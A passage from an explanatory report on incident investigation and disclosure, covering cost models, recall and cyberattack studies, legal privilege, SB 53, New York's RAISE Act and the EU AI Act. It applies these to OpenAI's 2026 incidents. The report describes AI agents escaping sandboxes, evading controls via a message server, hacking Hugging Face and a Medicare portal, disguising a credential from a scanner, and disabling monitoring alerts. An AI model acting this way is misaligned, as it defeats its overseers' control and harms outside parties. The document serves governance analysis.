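| | Expected cost | *q* = 0.1 | *q* = 0.25 | *q* = 0.5 |
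|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 100*q* | **10** | 25 | 50 |
| Investigate silently | 130*q* − 6 | 7 | 26.5 | 59 |
| Investigate and disclose | 34 | 34 | 34 | **34** |

The company loses least from silent inquiry when *q* is below 0.2, because 130*q* − 6 is then less than 100*q*. It loses least from ignoring the signal when *q* is between 0.2 and 0.34, and from disclosure when *q* is above 0.34. More exposure can therefore discourage inquiry at first and then compel it. If journalists and researchers raise *q* from 0.1 to 0.25, the company stops investigating because it is now more likely to have to admit that it knew. If they raise *q* to 0.5, the company investigates and discloses because it would lose more by keeping quiet.

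This result depends mainly on the extra loss of 30 for having known. Without it, a company would always lose less by inquiring silently than by staying ignorant. If the other numbers stay the same, the range in which ignorance brings the smallest loss disappears once the extra loss falls below about 18. It also disappears if the lessons are worth a little over 13 instead of 10, because that reduces the net loss from both kinds of inquiry. A company that expects the same fault to recur could easily value the lessons that highly.

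A rule requiring an inquiry would remove the option of ignoring the signal. The company would then investigate silently when *q* is below about 0.31 and disclose when it is above that. Such a rule could produce more investigations without more disclosure.

The model leaves out harm to other people, so a company in it can prefer not to know about an incident even when an inquiry would protect somebody. It also treats *q* as fixed. In practice an inquiry might raise *q*, because more employees would know about the incident and could talk to reporters.

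### Whether it pays to confess first

Disclosure can be the least damaging option only if people judge a company less harshly for admitting a problem than for being caught. Psychologists call revealing one's own wrongdoing before someone else does *stealing thunder*. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) cites legal, marketing and psychological research in which people viewed wrongdoers more favourably if they had confessed first.

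In their own main experiment, 201 Canadian undergraduates read about a politician who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. Some students learned this from an oversight committee and others from the politician. Some of the confessions also explained why he had come forward, how he had discovered the problem, or both. The students then rated him on nine-point scales. Across this and five similar experiments, either explanation made the wrongdoer seem more trustworthy and credible than a confession alone did, but no more expert.

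An investigation could therefore help a company's reputation before it has established every fact, because the company can describe how it found the problem. But the explanations in these experiments were flattering. The politician said he had investigated extensively and wanted to keep the public's trust. The researchers acknowledge that the effect might reverse if the true story were less flattering, for example if an employee had threatened to go public or the company had found the problem by luck.

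Audiences may also react differently if they see a confession as a tactic. In the experiment reported in *Weathering the crisis* (2016), stealing thunder worked when participants were not explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. In *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?*, Zhou and Shin compared six pairs of real crises in Western and non-Western settings. They concluded that the tactic may not work equally well in every culture, but six pairs are too few to show how much culture mattered.

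These studies compare confessing with being exposed by someone else. They support the idea that disclosure harms a company less than exposure does, but a company that stays silent may never be exposed. Its choice therefore also depends on *q*, the probability of exposure, which a participant in an experiment has no reason to consider.

### Carmakers and their reputations

In *The Liability of Good Reputation* (2006), Rhee and Haunschild used US car recalls from 1975 to 1999 to test whether a good reputation protects a carmaker, because people are slow to change their opinions, or makes a defect more shocking. The second idea fitted the data better. Carmakers with high reputations suffered a larger stock market penalty after recalls, though the penalty was smaller for those with few equally respected rivals and for specialists with a clear product identity.

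This suggests that a respected company has more to lose from admitting a fault, though it may also lose more if outsiders expose the fault. Doubling every reputational loss in the model, while leaving the cost and lessons of an inquiry unchanged, widens the range in which a company loses least by not investigating from 0.2–0.34 to 0.1–0.37. A company that has built its reputation on safety could therefore have a stronger reason than its rivals not to investigate. It could also have a stronger reason to prevent faults, which the model doesn't include.

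Rhee examined that second possibility in another study of US car recalls and found an inverted U-shaped relationship, which suggests that carmakers with middling reputations are at a disadvantage. The proposed explanation is that companies with either a strong or a weak reputation for quality have more motive to learn from defects. So a good reputation can increase the penalty for a recall and also encourage a company to avoid another.

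Timing can also change how much a company loses by disclosing. Carlist.my's *Study Shows Manufacturers Delay Recalls Until They Can Do It Together* describes research in which carmakers tended to announce recalls in clusters. The stock market penalty differed by as much as 67% between the first recall in a cluster and later ones. If a company in the model could cut its reputational loss from disclosure by 67%, disclosure would become the option with the smallest loss whenever *q* was above about 0.1. A competitor's announcement can therefore make a company more willing to disclose, even if it reveals nothing new about the company's own products.

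News coverage also seems to matter. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm’s Voluntary Product Recalls*, concluded that the media improve public safety by affecting managers' recall decisions. But by the time of a recall, the company usually knows about a defect, so recall data cannot show how many suspected defects companies chose not to examine.

### What investors punish

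Research on cyberattacks comes closer to the choice in the model because it separates companies that disclosed an attack from those that knew and kept quiet. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks between 2010 and 2015 on 156 companies listed on US stock markets. It counts an attack as withheld if an outside party discovered it after the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it.

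| | Attacks | Average change in share price over about a month, relative to the market |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed by the company | 143 | −0.72% |
| Withheld, then found by outsiders | 47 | −3.56% |
| Found by outsiders, described by the company as immaterial | 86 | +0.95% |

Only the fall in value after withheld attacks was statistically significant. A company worth $10 billion would lose $356 million after a withheld attack and $72 million after a disclosed one. At first sight, this is a strong argument for disclosure.

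But the withheld attacks also seem to have been worse. They scored an average of 4.92 on a ten-point severity index, compared with 4.32 for disclosed attacks. Among the few companies that published a damage estimate, withheld attacks cost an average of 1.81% of the company's market value and disclosed attacks 0.62%. Part of the larger fall is therefore a reaction to the attack itself, and companies appear to have been more likely to hide the attacks that investors most needed to know about.

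Amir and colleagues used differences between state laws to isolate the effect of withholding. Some states require companies to report certain breaches to the state attorney general, and companies incorporated there withheld 11.8% of attacks, compared with 19.0% elsewhere. After this correction, they found no separate penalty for withholding. This is weak evidence that no penalty exists, because only 51 attacks involved companies in those states and the estimated effect changed direction between the three-day and one-month periods.

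The study also cannot measure the extra loss that a company in the model suffers for having known about an attack. That would require comparing companies that hid an attack with companies that failed to notice one. The researchers suggest that investors would take late disclosure as a bad sign in either case. If so, ignorance gives a company little protection from investors, and the strongest reason to avoid an inquiry would have to come from courts and regulators.

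Amir and colleagues also estimated that managers disclose an attack once investors see about a 40% chance that a silent company is hiding one. In their model, investors mark down a silent company's share price according to this chance, and a manager discloses when admitting the attack would lower the price by less than the markdown. The estimate is twice the average fall in share price after disclosure, divided by the average fall after a withheld attack came out (2 × 0.72 / 3.56). The doubling assumes that losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly from zero up to the largest one a manager would admit. Without that assumption, the figure could be as low as 20%.

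The 40% is close to the 0.34 at which disclosure becomes cheapest in the invented example only by coincidence. The 40% is how strongly investors believe that a company is hiding something, and the 0.34 is the chance that somebody will find it.

The cyberattack data fit the upper half of the model, in which close scrutiny leads to disclosure. An average of 14.1 financial analysts followed the companies that disclosed attacks, compared with 9.9 for those that withheld news of them. The disclosing companies were also larger, so the analysts may not be the reason they disclosed. The lower half of the model, in which a moderate increase in scrutiny discourages inquiry, has no comparable support. The study covers only attacks that became public, so it leaves out suspicions that companies never followed up.

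Share prices are also an incomplete measure of reputation. In *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, Tosun found that the market reaction to a company's first publicly disclosed hack was short-lived, but that the attacks affected company policies for up to five years. Managers evidently respond to more than the first week's share price. Customers and employees may also lose trust without any visible effect on the market.

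### How legal privilege shapes an inquiry

A company that wants to investigate without creating evidence for its opponents can ask lawyers to run the inquiry. Shumaker's *Preserving Privilege in Cyber Incident Response*, a US law firm's guide, warns that regulators, private plaintiffs and shareholders seek unprotected reports. The first of the two main protections, *attorney-client privilege*, covers confidential communications made to get or give legal advice, and can extend to outside specialists whose help the lawyer needs, according to Shumaker. The second, *work-product protection*, covers documents prepared because the company anticipates a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts. For example, sending a server log to a lawyer doesn't make the log privileged, although the company can withhold the lawyer's analysis of it.

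The reason for opening an inquiry can determine how well the law protects it from disclosure. In a case about a data breach at the retailer Target, the court considered whether the company would have investigated without the prospect of litigation, according to JD Supra's *Evaluating Stand-Alone Privilege for Cybersecurity Info*. Under this test, a company that investigates only when it expects a lawsuit has a better claim to secrecy than one that routinely investigates every incident on a fixed list, because a court could decide that the routine reports are ordinary business records.

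*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, by Schwarcz and colleagues, draws on 69 interviews with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers and others, conducted between 2020 and 2022. It found that trying to preserve privilege affects an inquiry from the start. A lawyer often hires the investigators, because courts consider who hired, supervised and paid them. Some lawyers insist on a firm with little experience of the client's networks, so that its work looks like help with a legal case. The investigators then have to learn how the systems work during an emergency, and may not be allowed to talk freely with the employees who know.

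Privilege also affects what people write down. None of the 23 lawyers interviewed always encouraged a final written report, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups". When lawyers did allow a report, they often edited it heavily and removed recommendations, and one asked for "no adjectives, no adverbs".

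Several lawyers were more willing to commission a report if the company's security had been good, and less willing if it had been very poor. The written record therefore tends to omit the incidents people could learn the most from. Investigators said that without written recommendations, technical staff find it harder to persuade managers to pay for improvements, and what was learned can be lost when employees leave.

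Lawyers also limit who can see the findings, because showing a privileged document to an outsider may end the privilege. They routinely refuse to give written material to insurers, regulators and the police, although many will brief the police orally. Some companies write a separate document for a regulator that requires one. Even inside the company, lawyers may restrict the investigators' conclusions to a few people.

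Good arguments support some of this. Shumaker says the aim is to allow candid analysis, not to hide adverse facts. People are more likely to suggest an embarrassing explanation if it won't appear in a lawsuit after they have ruled it out. Early theories are often wrong, so removing speculation can make a report more accurate. Removing it can also be fairer to an employee whom colleagues blamed before anyone checked the evidence. Lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that some investigators' recommendations are standard lists that advertise further services.

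Morrison Foerster's *Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege* makes the defensive case more plainly, warning that unprotected documents can make later disputes harder to settle on favourable terms. Both firms sell this kind of advice, so they have an interest in presenting the risk as serious. Schwarcz and colleagues think lawyers often exaggerate it. The law firms most committed to secrecy tend to handle smaller incidents, which are less likely to lead to expensive lawsuits, and judges often refuse to recognise the privilege.

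Their interviews are good evidence of how lawyers and investigators work, but they do not measure how many later attacks a written report would have prevented. The interviews also cover companies that were victims of cyberattacks. An AI company whose own agent attacked somebody else may face greater legal risk, and so could have even more reason to involve lawyers early.

In the model, if privilege reduces the extra loss for having known from 30 to 15, ignorance is never the company's best option. But if the precautions taken to preserve privilege also reduce the value of the lessons from 10 to 7, silent inquiry is again worse for the company than ignorance when *q* is above 0.2. Privilege can therefore make a company more willing to start an inquiry and less likely to learn from it. At OpenAI, where people dispute whether legal advisers resisted a wider inquiry, the public cannot tell which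 effect was stronger.

A company can also limit an inquiry without using privilege. According to Nolan, OpenAI set narrow terms for the outside review of the Hugging Face breach and gave the researchers only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups depend on OpenAI's goodwill for future access. A company has a reputational reason to commission an outside review, which can reassure the public, and also to keep its scope narrow.

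### Protected reporting schemes

Some industries protect safety information without requiring a lawyer to run the inquiry. US airlines can set up an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP) by agreement with their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and usually with a labour union. A pilot or mechanic who makes a mistake can report it to a committee with a member from each party. If the committee accepts the report, the FAA generally does not seek a fine or suspend the employee's licence, and the committee can recommend retraining or a change of procedure. Reports involving crimes, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety do not qualify.

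The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects the reports and analyses of mistakes that a US hospital sends to a *patient safety organisation*, which collects them from many hospitals and looks for common causes. Plaintiffs generally cannot obtain this material for a lawsuit, so the hospital can discuss its errors candidly. Plaintiffs can still obtain the patient's medical record, which contains the basic evidence of what happened.

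| | What it protects | Who can learn from it | What stays outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney-client privilege | Communications for legal advice | The company and its lawyers, unless the company gives up the privilege | Underlying facts |
| ASAP | Employees who report mistakes | The airline, the union and the FAA | Crimes and intentional disregard for safety |
| Patient-safety privilege | A hospital's reports and analyses | The hospital and the patient safety organisation | Medical records |

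Unlike attorney-client privilege, both safety schemes give outsiders a way to see the findings without making them generally available to plaintiffs. A 2015 US law offers similar protection to companies that share certain technical information about cybersecurity threats with the federal government. Schwarcz and colleagues consider it too narrow to solve the problems they found. It encourages companies to share information they already have, but gives them little reason to investigate thoroughly or write anything down.

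They propose protecting the records of a company's response to an attack while requiring the company to disclose specific evidence and analysis in a standard form. Plaintiffs and regulators would rely on the required disclosure, so the company would have less reason to keep its own inquiry vague. They oppose extending the privilege to security work done before an attack, because that could hide evidence that a company had ignored obvious precautions.

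An AI company could adopt parts of these schemes, but ASAP would be difficult to copy in full. The FAA can offer leniency because it has the power to punish pilots and mechanics. An AI researcher is more likely to worry about a manager's reaction or losing a job than about a regulator. A comparable scheme would therefore need a binding promise of leniency from the company, and someone outside the researcher's team to judge whether the company had kept it.

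Protection also doesn't help if nobody recognises the incident. The patient-safety privilege had been available to US hospitals for more than a decade when they treated the patients in the inspector general's later study, but they still overlooked much of the harm.

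## Legal duties, regulators and courts

A company may also investigate an incident because the law requires it to, or because a regulator or court demands an explanation. A *duty to report* an incident to an authority is different from a *duty to investigate* its causes. California and New York have passed laws on the most capable AI models. These laws require companies to report some incidents but let them decide how thoroughly to investigate.

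### How a deadline can force an inquiry

A company that must report certain incidents has to find out whether it has had one. If a law covers only incidents that injure people, staff must check for injuries. If it covers models that deceive their developers, someone must compare what a model wrote with what it did. A reporting deadline also limits how long staff can wait to triage a possible incident.

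How much a reporting deadline encourages companies to investigate depends on when it starts. If it runs from the incident, a company has a reason to search its logs regularly, but it could break the law by missing something that no reasonable search would have found. If it runs from discovery, a company can avoid having to report by not looking for incidents. Lawmakers can compromise by starting the deadline once a company has facts that should make it suspect an incident, even if nobody there has drawn that conclusion.

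### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of *frontier models*, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The legal database Counsel Stack reproduces its definitions, under which a *critical safety incident* is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
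- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without supervision, or evading control.

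Developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the statute, the 15 days run from discovery, although a state Assembly committee's analysis describes them as running from the incident.

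The report must contain the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Under Counsel Stack's copy of the reporting rules, developers don't have to identify the cause, but they may file an amended report if they learn more. The largest developers must also publish a framework covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, so they need a procedure. The state doesn't specify how thoroughly they must investigate.

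*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, from the California public broadcaster KQED, argues that the state's AI law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. It says the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Both claims are too broad. The law's provision on deception requires no injury and excludes only tests designed to elicit deception, whereas OpenAI's test measured hacking ability.

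KQED may still be right about the breach. Nobody died or suffered a known injury, so OpenAI had to report it only if its agents had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents evaded OpenAI's controls by passing messages through a server and taking control of it, but a model can evade a control without deceiving anyone, and the statute doesn't define "deceptive techniques".

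Two other cases fit the provision better because each involved a model interfering with its developer's monitoring. In one, the OpenAI model disguised a credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes the other, in which OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The developer would still have to judge whether catastrophic risk had materially increased, which requires knowing what the model was trying to do and what it could have achieved. This provision could therefore force a more thorough inquiry than the ones that depend on injury.

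The public cannot easily check how OpenAI made that judgement. Incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will send the legislature its first anonymised summary in 2027.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original version in December 2025 after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. The amended act largely follows California's definitions but sets a deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents, compared with California's 15 days.

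According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), New York's 72 hours start when a developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to establish a reasonable belief that one has. If a monitoring alert on Monday shows that a model has hidden a dangerous action from its developer, but nobody classifies the alert for a month, a developer in California could argue that it discovered the incident only when staff recognised it, whereas in New York the 72 hours could start on Monday.

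The shorter deadline also makes it more important to settle whose knowledge counts. One team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders of the July response did not know about it. If a similar case met New York's definition, a regulator could argue that the company had the necessary facts as soon as the first team did. The company would then have a legal reason to improve escalation, because it could miss the deadline if a team did not pass on what it saw.

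New York does not require the first report to explain the cause either. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the same four items for the report as California's law. A company has 72 hours to report, which may be only enough time to establish that an incident happened.

The original act's broader definition covered a model autonomously behaving in ways no user had requested, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls, if the event provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Lawmakers repealed that text when they adopted the amended version in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The change makes compliance easier for developers operating in both states, but removes some warnings that come before any injury.

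### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems that companies build with them. Developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, a category for the most capable models, must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later.

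The act defines a *serious incident* as one that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives developers a more detailed way to comply. Signing is voluntary, and OpenAI has signed. Signatories agree to investigate the causes and effects of serious incidents. Their reports are supposed to include the chain of events and a *root cause analysis*, which explains what the model produced, what contributed to it and which safeguards failed. A company that lacks some of this information must record what is missing.

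The Code requires several reports so that companies can report quickly and add detail later. The first is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of incident. The company must then provide updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report no later than 60 days after that. OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July, so the Code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have expired on 25 July. OpenAI had announced the breach by then but did not publish its technical report until 26 August.

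The AI Act contains a more direct duty to investigate, but it applies to *high-risk systems*, such as AI that screens job applicants. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must carry out the necessary investigations without delay, including a risk assessment and corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This duty will have little effect until the EU's rules for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027.

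| | First report due | What the company must establish about causes | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | Nothing specific | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act | 72 hours after determination or reasonable belief | Nothing specific | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | "Without undue delay" | Relevant information and possible corrective measures | August 2025 |
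| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | Root cause analysis | August 2025, for signatories |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | 2 to 15 days after learning of the incident | Whatever the necessary investigations find | December 2027 |

### Whether the German wiki incident was reportable

The wiki incident is hard to classify under these definitions because OpenAI's agents did something forbidden on a large scale without causing conventional damage. *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the Code sets deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents "fits neither category cleanly".

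The Code's text largely supports her. Its two-day deadline covers serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and a nearly abandoned website for programmers is not critical infrastructure. The ten-day deadline covers deaths, and the 15-day deadline covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, as well as breaches of fundamental-rights rules. The moderator's long cleanup was a real burden on him, but it was hardly serious harm to property.

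The closest match is the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. But anyone could edit the wiki, so the agents didn't have to steal a password or defeat its security. A regulator could make a stronger case by treating the wiki activity as part of one campaign across dozens of websites, especially since some agents used other people's access keys elsewhere. So whether the incident was reportable may depend on how the regulator groups the events.

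There is also some doubt about whether the AI Act applies. It exempts research, testing and development before a model's release, but not testing in real-world conditions. Agents that post on a public website are acting in the real world, but lawmakers may not have had this kind of test in mind.

The incident report that the Commission received about the wiki doesn't settle the legal question, because a company may report an incident voluntarily or as a precaution.

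California's definition fits the wiki incident no better. The incident caused no known injury, and the public evidence doesn't show that the agents deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. A proposed US federal law, the FRONTIER bill, would come closer. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a non-lawyer's commentary on the bill, explains that three of the bill's four triggers for a critical safety incident require no harm, including one for loss of control over a model. It interprets that trigger as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. The wiki agents had permission to read the web, so a regulator would still have to decide whether their unauthorised posting amounted to a loss of control.

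A broad trigger of this kind could overwhelm regulators if it covered all the tens of thousands of cases that AI companies are reportedly examining, but it would be manageable if it covered only events serious enough for a company to describe as losing control. California says OpenAI has admitted to more than 80 such events.

### Inquiries by US and Australian officials

Officials can demand answers about an incident even when no law required the company to report it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, is investigating the AI industry. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) says the investigation followed the Hugging Face breach and that such inquiries can take years. But *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (Axios, 2026) reports that the investigation was under way before OpenAI disclosed the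 breach. If so, the breach did not start the investigation, though it may have widened it.

Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). Congress can obtain documents and testimony, but it cannot fine a company for what it finds.

US states moved faster. Several attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August, two weeks after it disclosed the breach. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) called the company's products an imminent risk to their states and promised "decisive action". Later that month, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced an inquiry into whether OpenAI had violated the state's consumer protection laws (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

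According to Myrow, 15 states besides California have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the breach. The demands don't require the company to study those records, but they guard against further losses of evidence like the erased message board.

Australia's inquiry concerned a June 2026 break-in by an OpenAI agent to a portal containing statistics from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI notified the Australian government in September, and officials took up the case at a hearing in October. The notification date doesn't show when OpenAI discovered the break-in. If the company found it only in September while searching old logs, a shorter reporting deadline would not have helped. Officials at a hearing can ask when the company discovered the break-in as well as when it happened.

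Accounts also differ on how sensitive the data was. Myrow calls the site a health statistics portal, while California's lawsuit refers more generally to foreign government databases storing "sensitive health information". Statistics that don't identify anyone would pose much less risk to patients than individual medical records.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Vanguard USA reports that he opened a formal investigation in September and served the company with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence, later that month. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates a subpoena to October. Bonta's office refers to more than one subpoena, so both dates may be right.

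In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without enough monitoring. It also alleges that, in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the company "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. The complaint makes two legal claims, under California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that affects a community or a considerable number of people.

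OpenAI allegedly admitted to Bonta's office recently that it had lost control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". Officials have described this figure in different ways. Bonta called the breach "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, while The Vanguard USA quotes his office as referring to "at least 80 cyber incidents". These descriptions differ in meaning, because an agent can escape its developer's control without attacking anyone. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported the cases itself and that nobody has separately confirmed 80 cyberattacks.

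The figure is higher than the number OpenAI had disclosed publicly, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If the complaint is accurate, state pressure led OpenAI to disclose more than it had voluntarily. But OpenAI must already have detected and counted the cases to give the state a number, so this is better evidence that legal pressure leads to disclosure than to investigation.

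Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his inquiry by supplying mostly public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, denied that the company had stonewalled the state. He said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face one. He also said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Anthropic's break-ins support his point that the problem extends beyond OpenAI, but they don't address the allegation that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading.

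The state is asking for court-ordered changes, repayment of profits and a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than what OpenAI says it spends per day reviewing agent logs. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by the number of people misled. An order to monitor agents more closely could still matter more than the penalties.

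Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the lawsuit might also produce a fuller record of the incidents through *discovery*, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence. A settlement before trial could keep much of that record from the public.

The state's complaint relies partly on OpenAI's own publications, including its October report of agents disabling monitoring and later research on the difficulty of supervising capable models. Other companies may conclude that publishing candid findings helps future opponents in court. But the state also treats missed warnings as a failure, so declining to investigate gives a company little protection from a similar suit.

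No court has ruled on the allegations. In his weekly newsletter on 22 November, Bonta again accused OpenAI of disregarding red flags, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*.

### Whether companies learn as much under compulsion

A company that investigates because it has to may do only what the authority demands. Pamela Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee found some evidence for this in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (2004), a study of carmakers that sold passenger cars in the US between 1966 and 1999. They compared voluntary recalls with those that regulators mandated, and measured learning by whether a carmaker had fewer mandated recalls afterwards. By this measure, carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls. Haunschild and Rhee attributed the difference at least partly to shallower learning after mandated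 ones.

An engineer trying to prevent a repeat may check other models for the same fault, but someone answering a regulator has less reason to look beyond the part named in the order. Similarly, an AI company facing several official inquiries could assign its best investigators to answer questions about Hugging Face instead of looking for problems nobody has asked about.

The study is limited evidence for this. Carmakers did not choose at random which recalls to make voluntarily, so mandated recalls may have involved harder defects or less careful companies. The measure of learning is also ambiguous. A carmaker can reduce its mandated recalls by building safer cars, or by recalling defective ones before the regulator intervenes. Earlier recalls are valuable, but they don't show that the company understood its defects better. A company can also recall cars to fix a defect without much inquiry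 into how it arose.

Supporters of legal duties can reply that voluntary systems miss problems that companies prefer not to see. Haunschild and Rhee's study, like other research on recalls, leaves out defects that carmakers never pursued. General Motors, for example, was slow to pursue a faulty ignition switch. Its engineers knew for years that the switch could shut off the engine of a moving car, but they classified this as a customer convenience problem instead of a safety problem. The fault could also disable the airbags. The company did not begin its recall until 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

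General Motors already had a legal duty to report safety defects, but its staff treated the switch as an inconvenience and so avoided recognising that the duty applied. An AI company could do the same by classifying an escape as a research finding, so New York's reasonable-belief standard may matter more than its shorter deadline.

A company can learn more overall when the law requires it to investigate incidents, even if it learns less from each investigation. In an invented example, a company has 100 serious incidents and voluntarily investigates 30, learning 10 units from each, for a total of 300. A new law then makes it investigate all 100. If it treats every investigation as a formality and learns only 4 units from each, the total still rises to 400. If it learned less than 3 units from each, it would learn less overall than before, and the 70 extra investigations would also take up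 staff time that could go into fixing problems.

A law could reduce this loss by requiring an inquiry while letting the company choose its methods and pursue related problems. The EU's Code comes close to this for serious incidents, because it requires a root cause analysis but doesn't prescribe the method.

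## Incident reviews compared with the chain of command

A company that investigates an incident must choose who does it. The obvious choice is the managers already in charge. They are part of the *chain of command*, the line of authority that carries orders down and reports up, and they decide what happens next, such as whether a test continues. The alternative is an *incident review*, a temporary inquiry across departments into what happened and why. Its members may come from inside or outside the company, and they return to their usual work when it ends.

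| | Chain of command | Incident review |
|---|---|---|
| Who can start one | It already exists, and a manager can order an inquiry within his or her own area | A senior manager or the board, or a rule that requires a review |
| Who sets its scope | The manager responsible for the work | Whoever opens the review, sometimes after negotiation with its members |
| To whom it reports | The next manager up | Executives, the board or the public |
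| How it protects witnesses | General rules against retaliation | Sometimes a promise of confidentiality or of no punishment |
| Whether its findings bind | Orders bind the people below | Usually not, because the review can only recommend |

Companies need a chain of command so that an engineer can stop a dangerous test at night without waiting for a panel to meet. They also need incident reviews, because the causes of an incident often lie in how departments work together, and in a large company the lowest manager with authority over everyone involved may be the chief executive.

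Managers who review their own decisions have a conflict of interest. A manager who approved a test has a motive to conclude that approving it was reasonable. Even an honest manager remembers the reasons for the decision and may still find them convincing. The witnesses are often the manager's own staff, who would have to tell the person who sets their pay that the decision was wrong.

A review by outsiders avoids most of these problems but may lack the authority to stop work. In that case, the dangerous activity may continue while the reviewers read logs, and managers can ignore their report.

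### Columbia

The loss of the space shuttle *Columbia* shows how a chain of command can block an inquiry that several people want. On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts saw the impact on film the next day but could not see the damage. The US military might have been able to photograph the wing in orbit. The *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report* (2003) describes three separate requests for pictures, all of which failed.

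The first request came from the head of the group that studied the launch film, and the second from a manager at a contractor. The third came from the Debris Assessment Team, the engineers responsible for working out how bad the damage was. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's leaders, sent it through his own engineering department rather than through the managers running the mission. The board thought this made the request look useful to engineers rather than necessary for the flight.

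On 22 January a shuttle manager asked the Defense Department for help. Linda Ham, who chaired the team of managers running the mission, then asked colleagues whether anyone had an official requirement for pictures. She found nobody who did and ended the effort, without consulting the Debris Assessment Team. Rocha wrote an email that called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", but never sent it. He told the board he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as *Columbia* returned to Earth, and all seven astronauts died.

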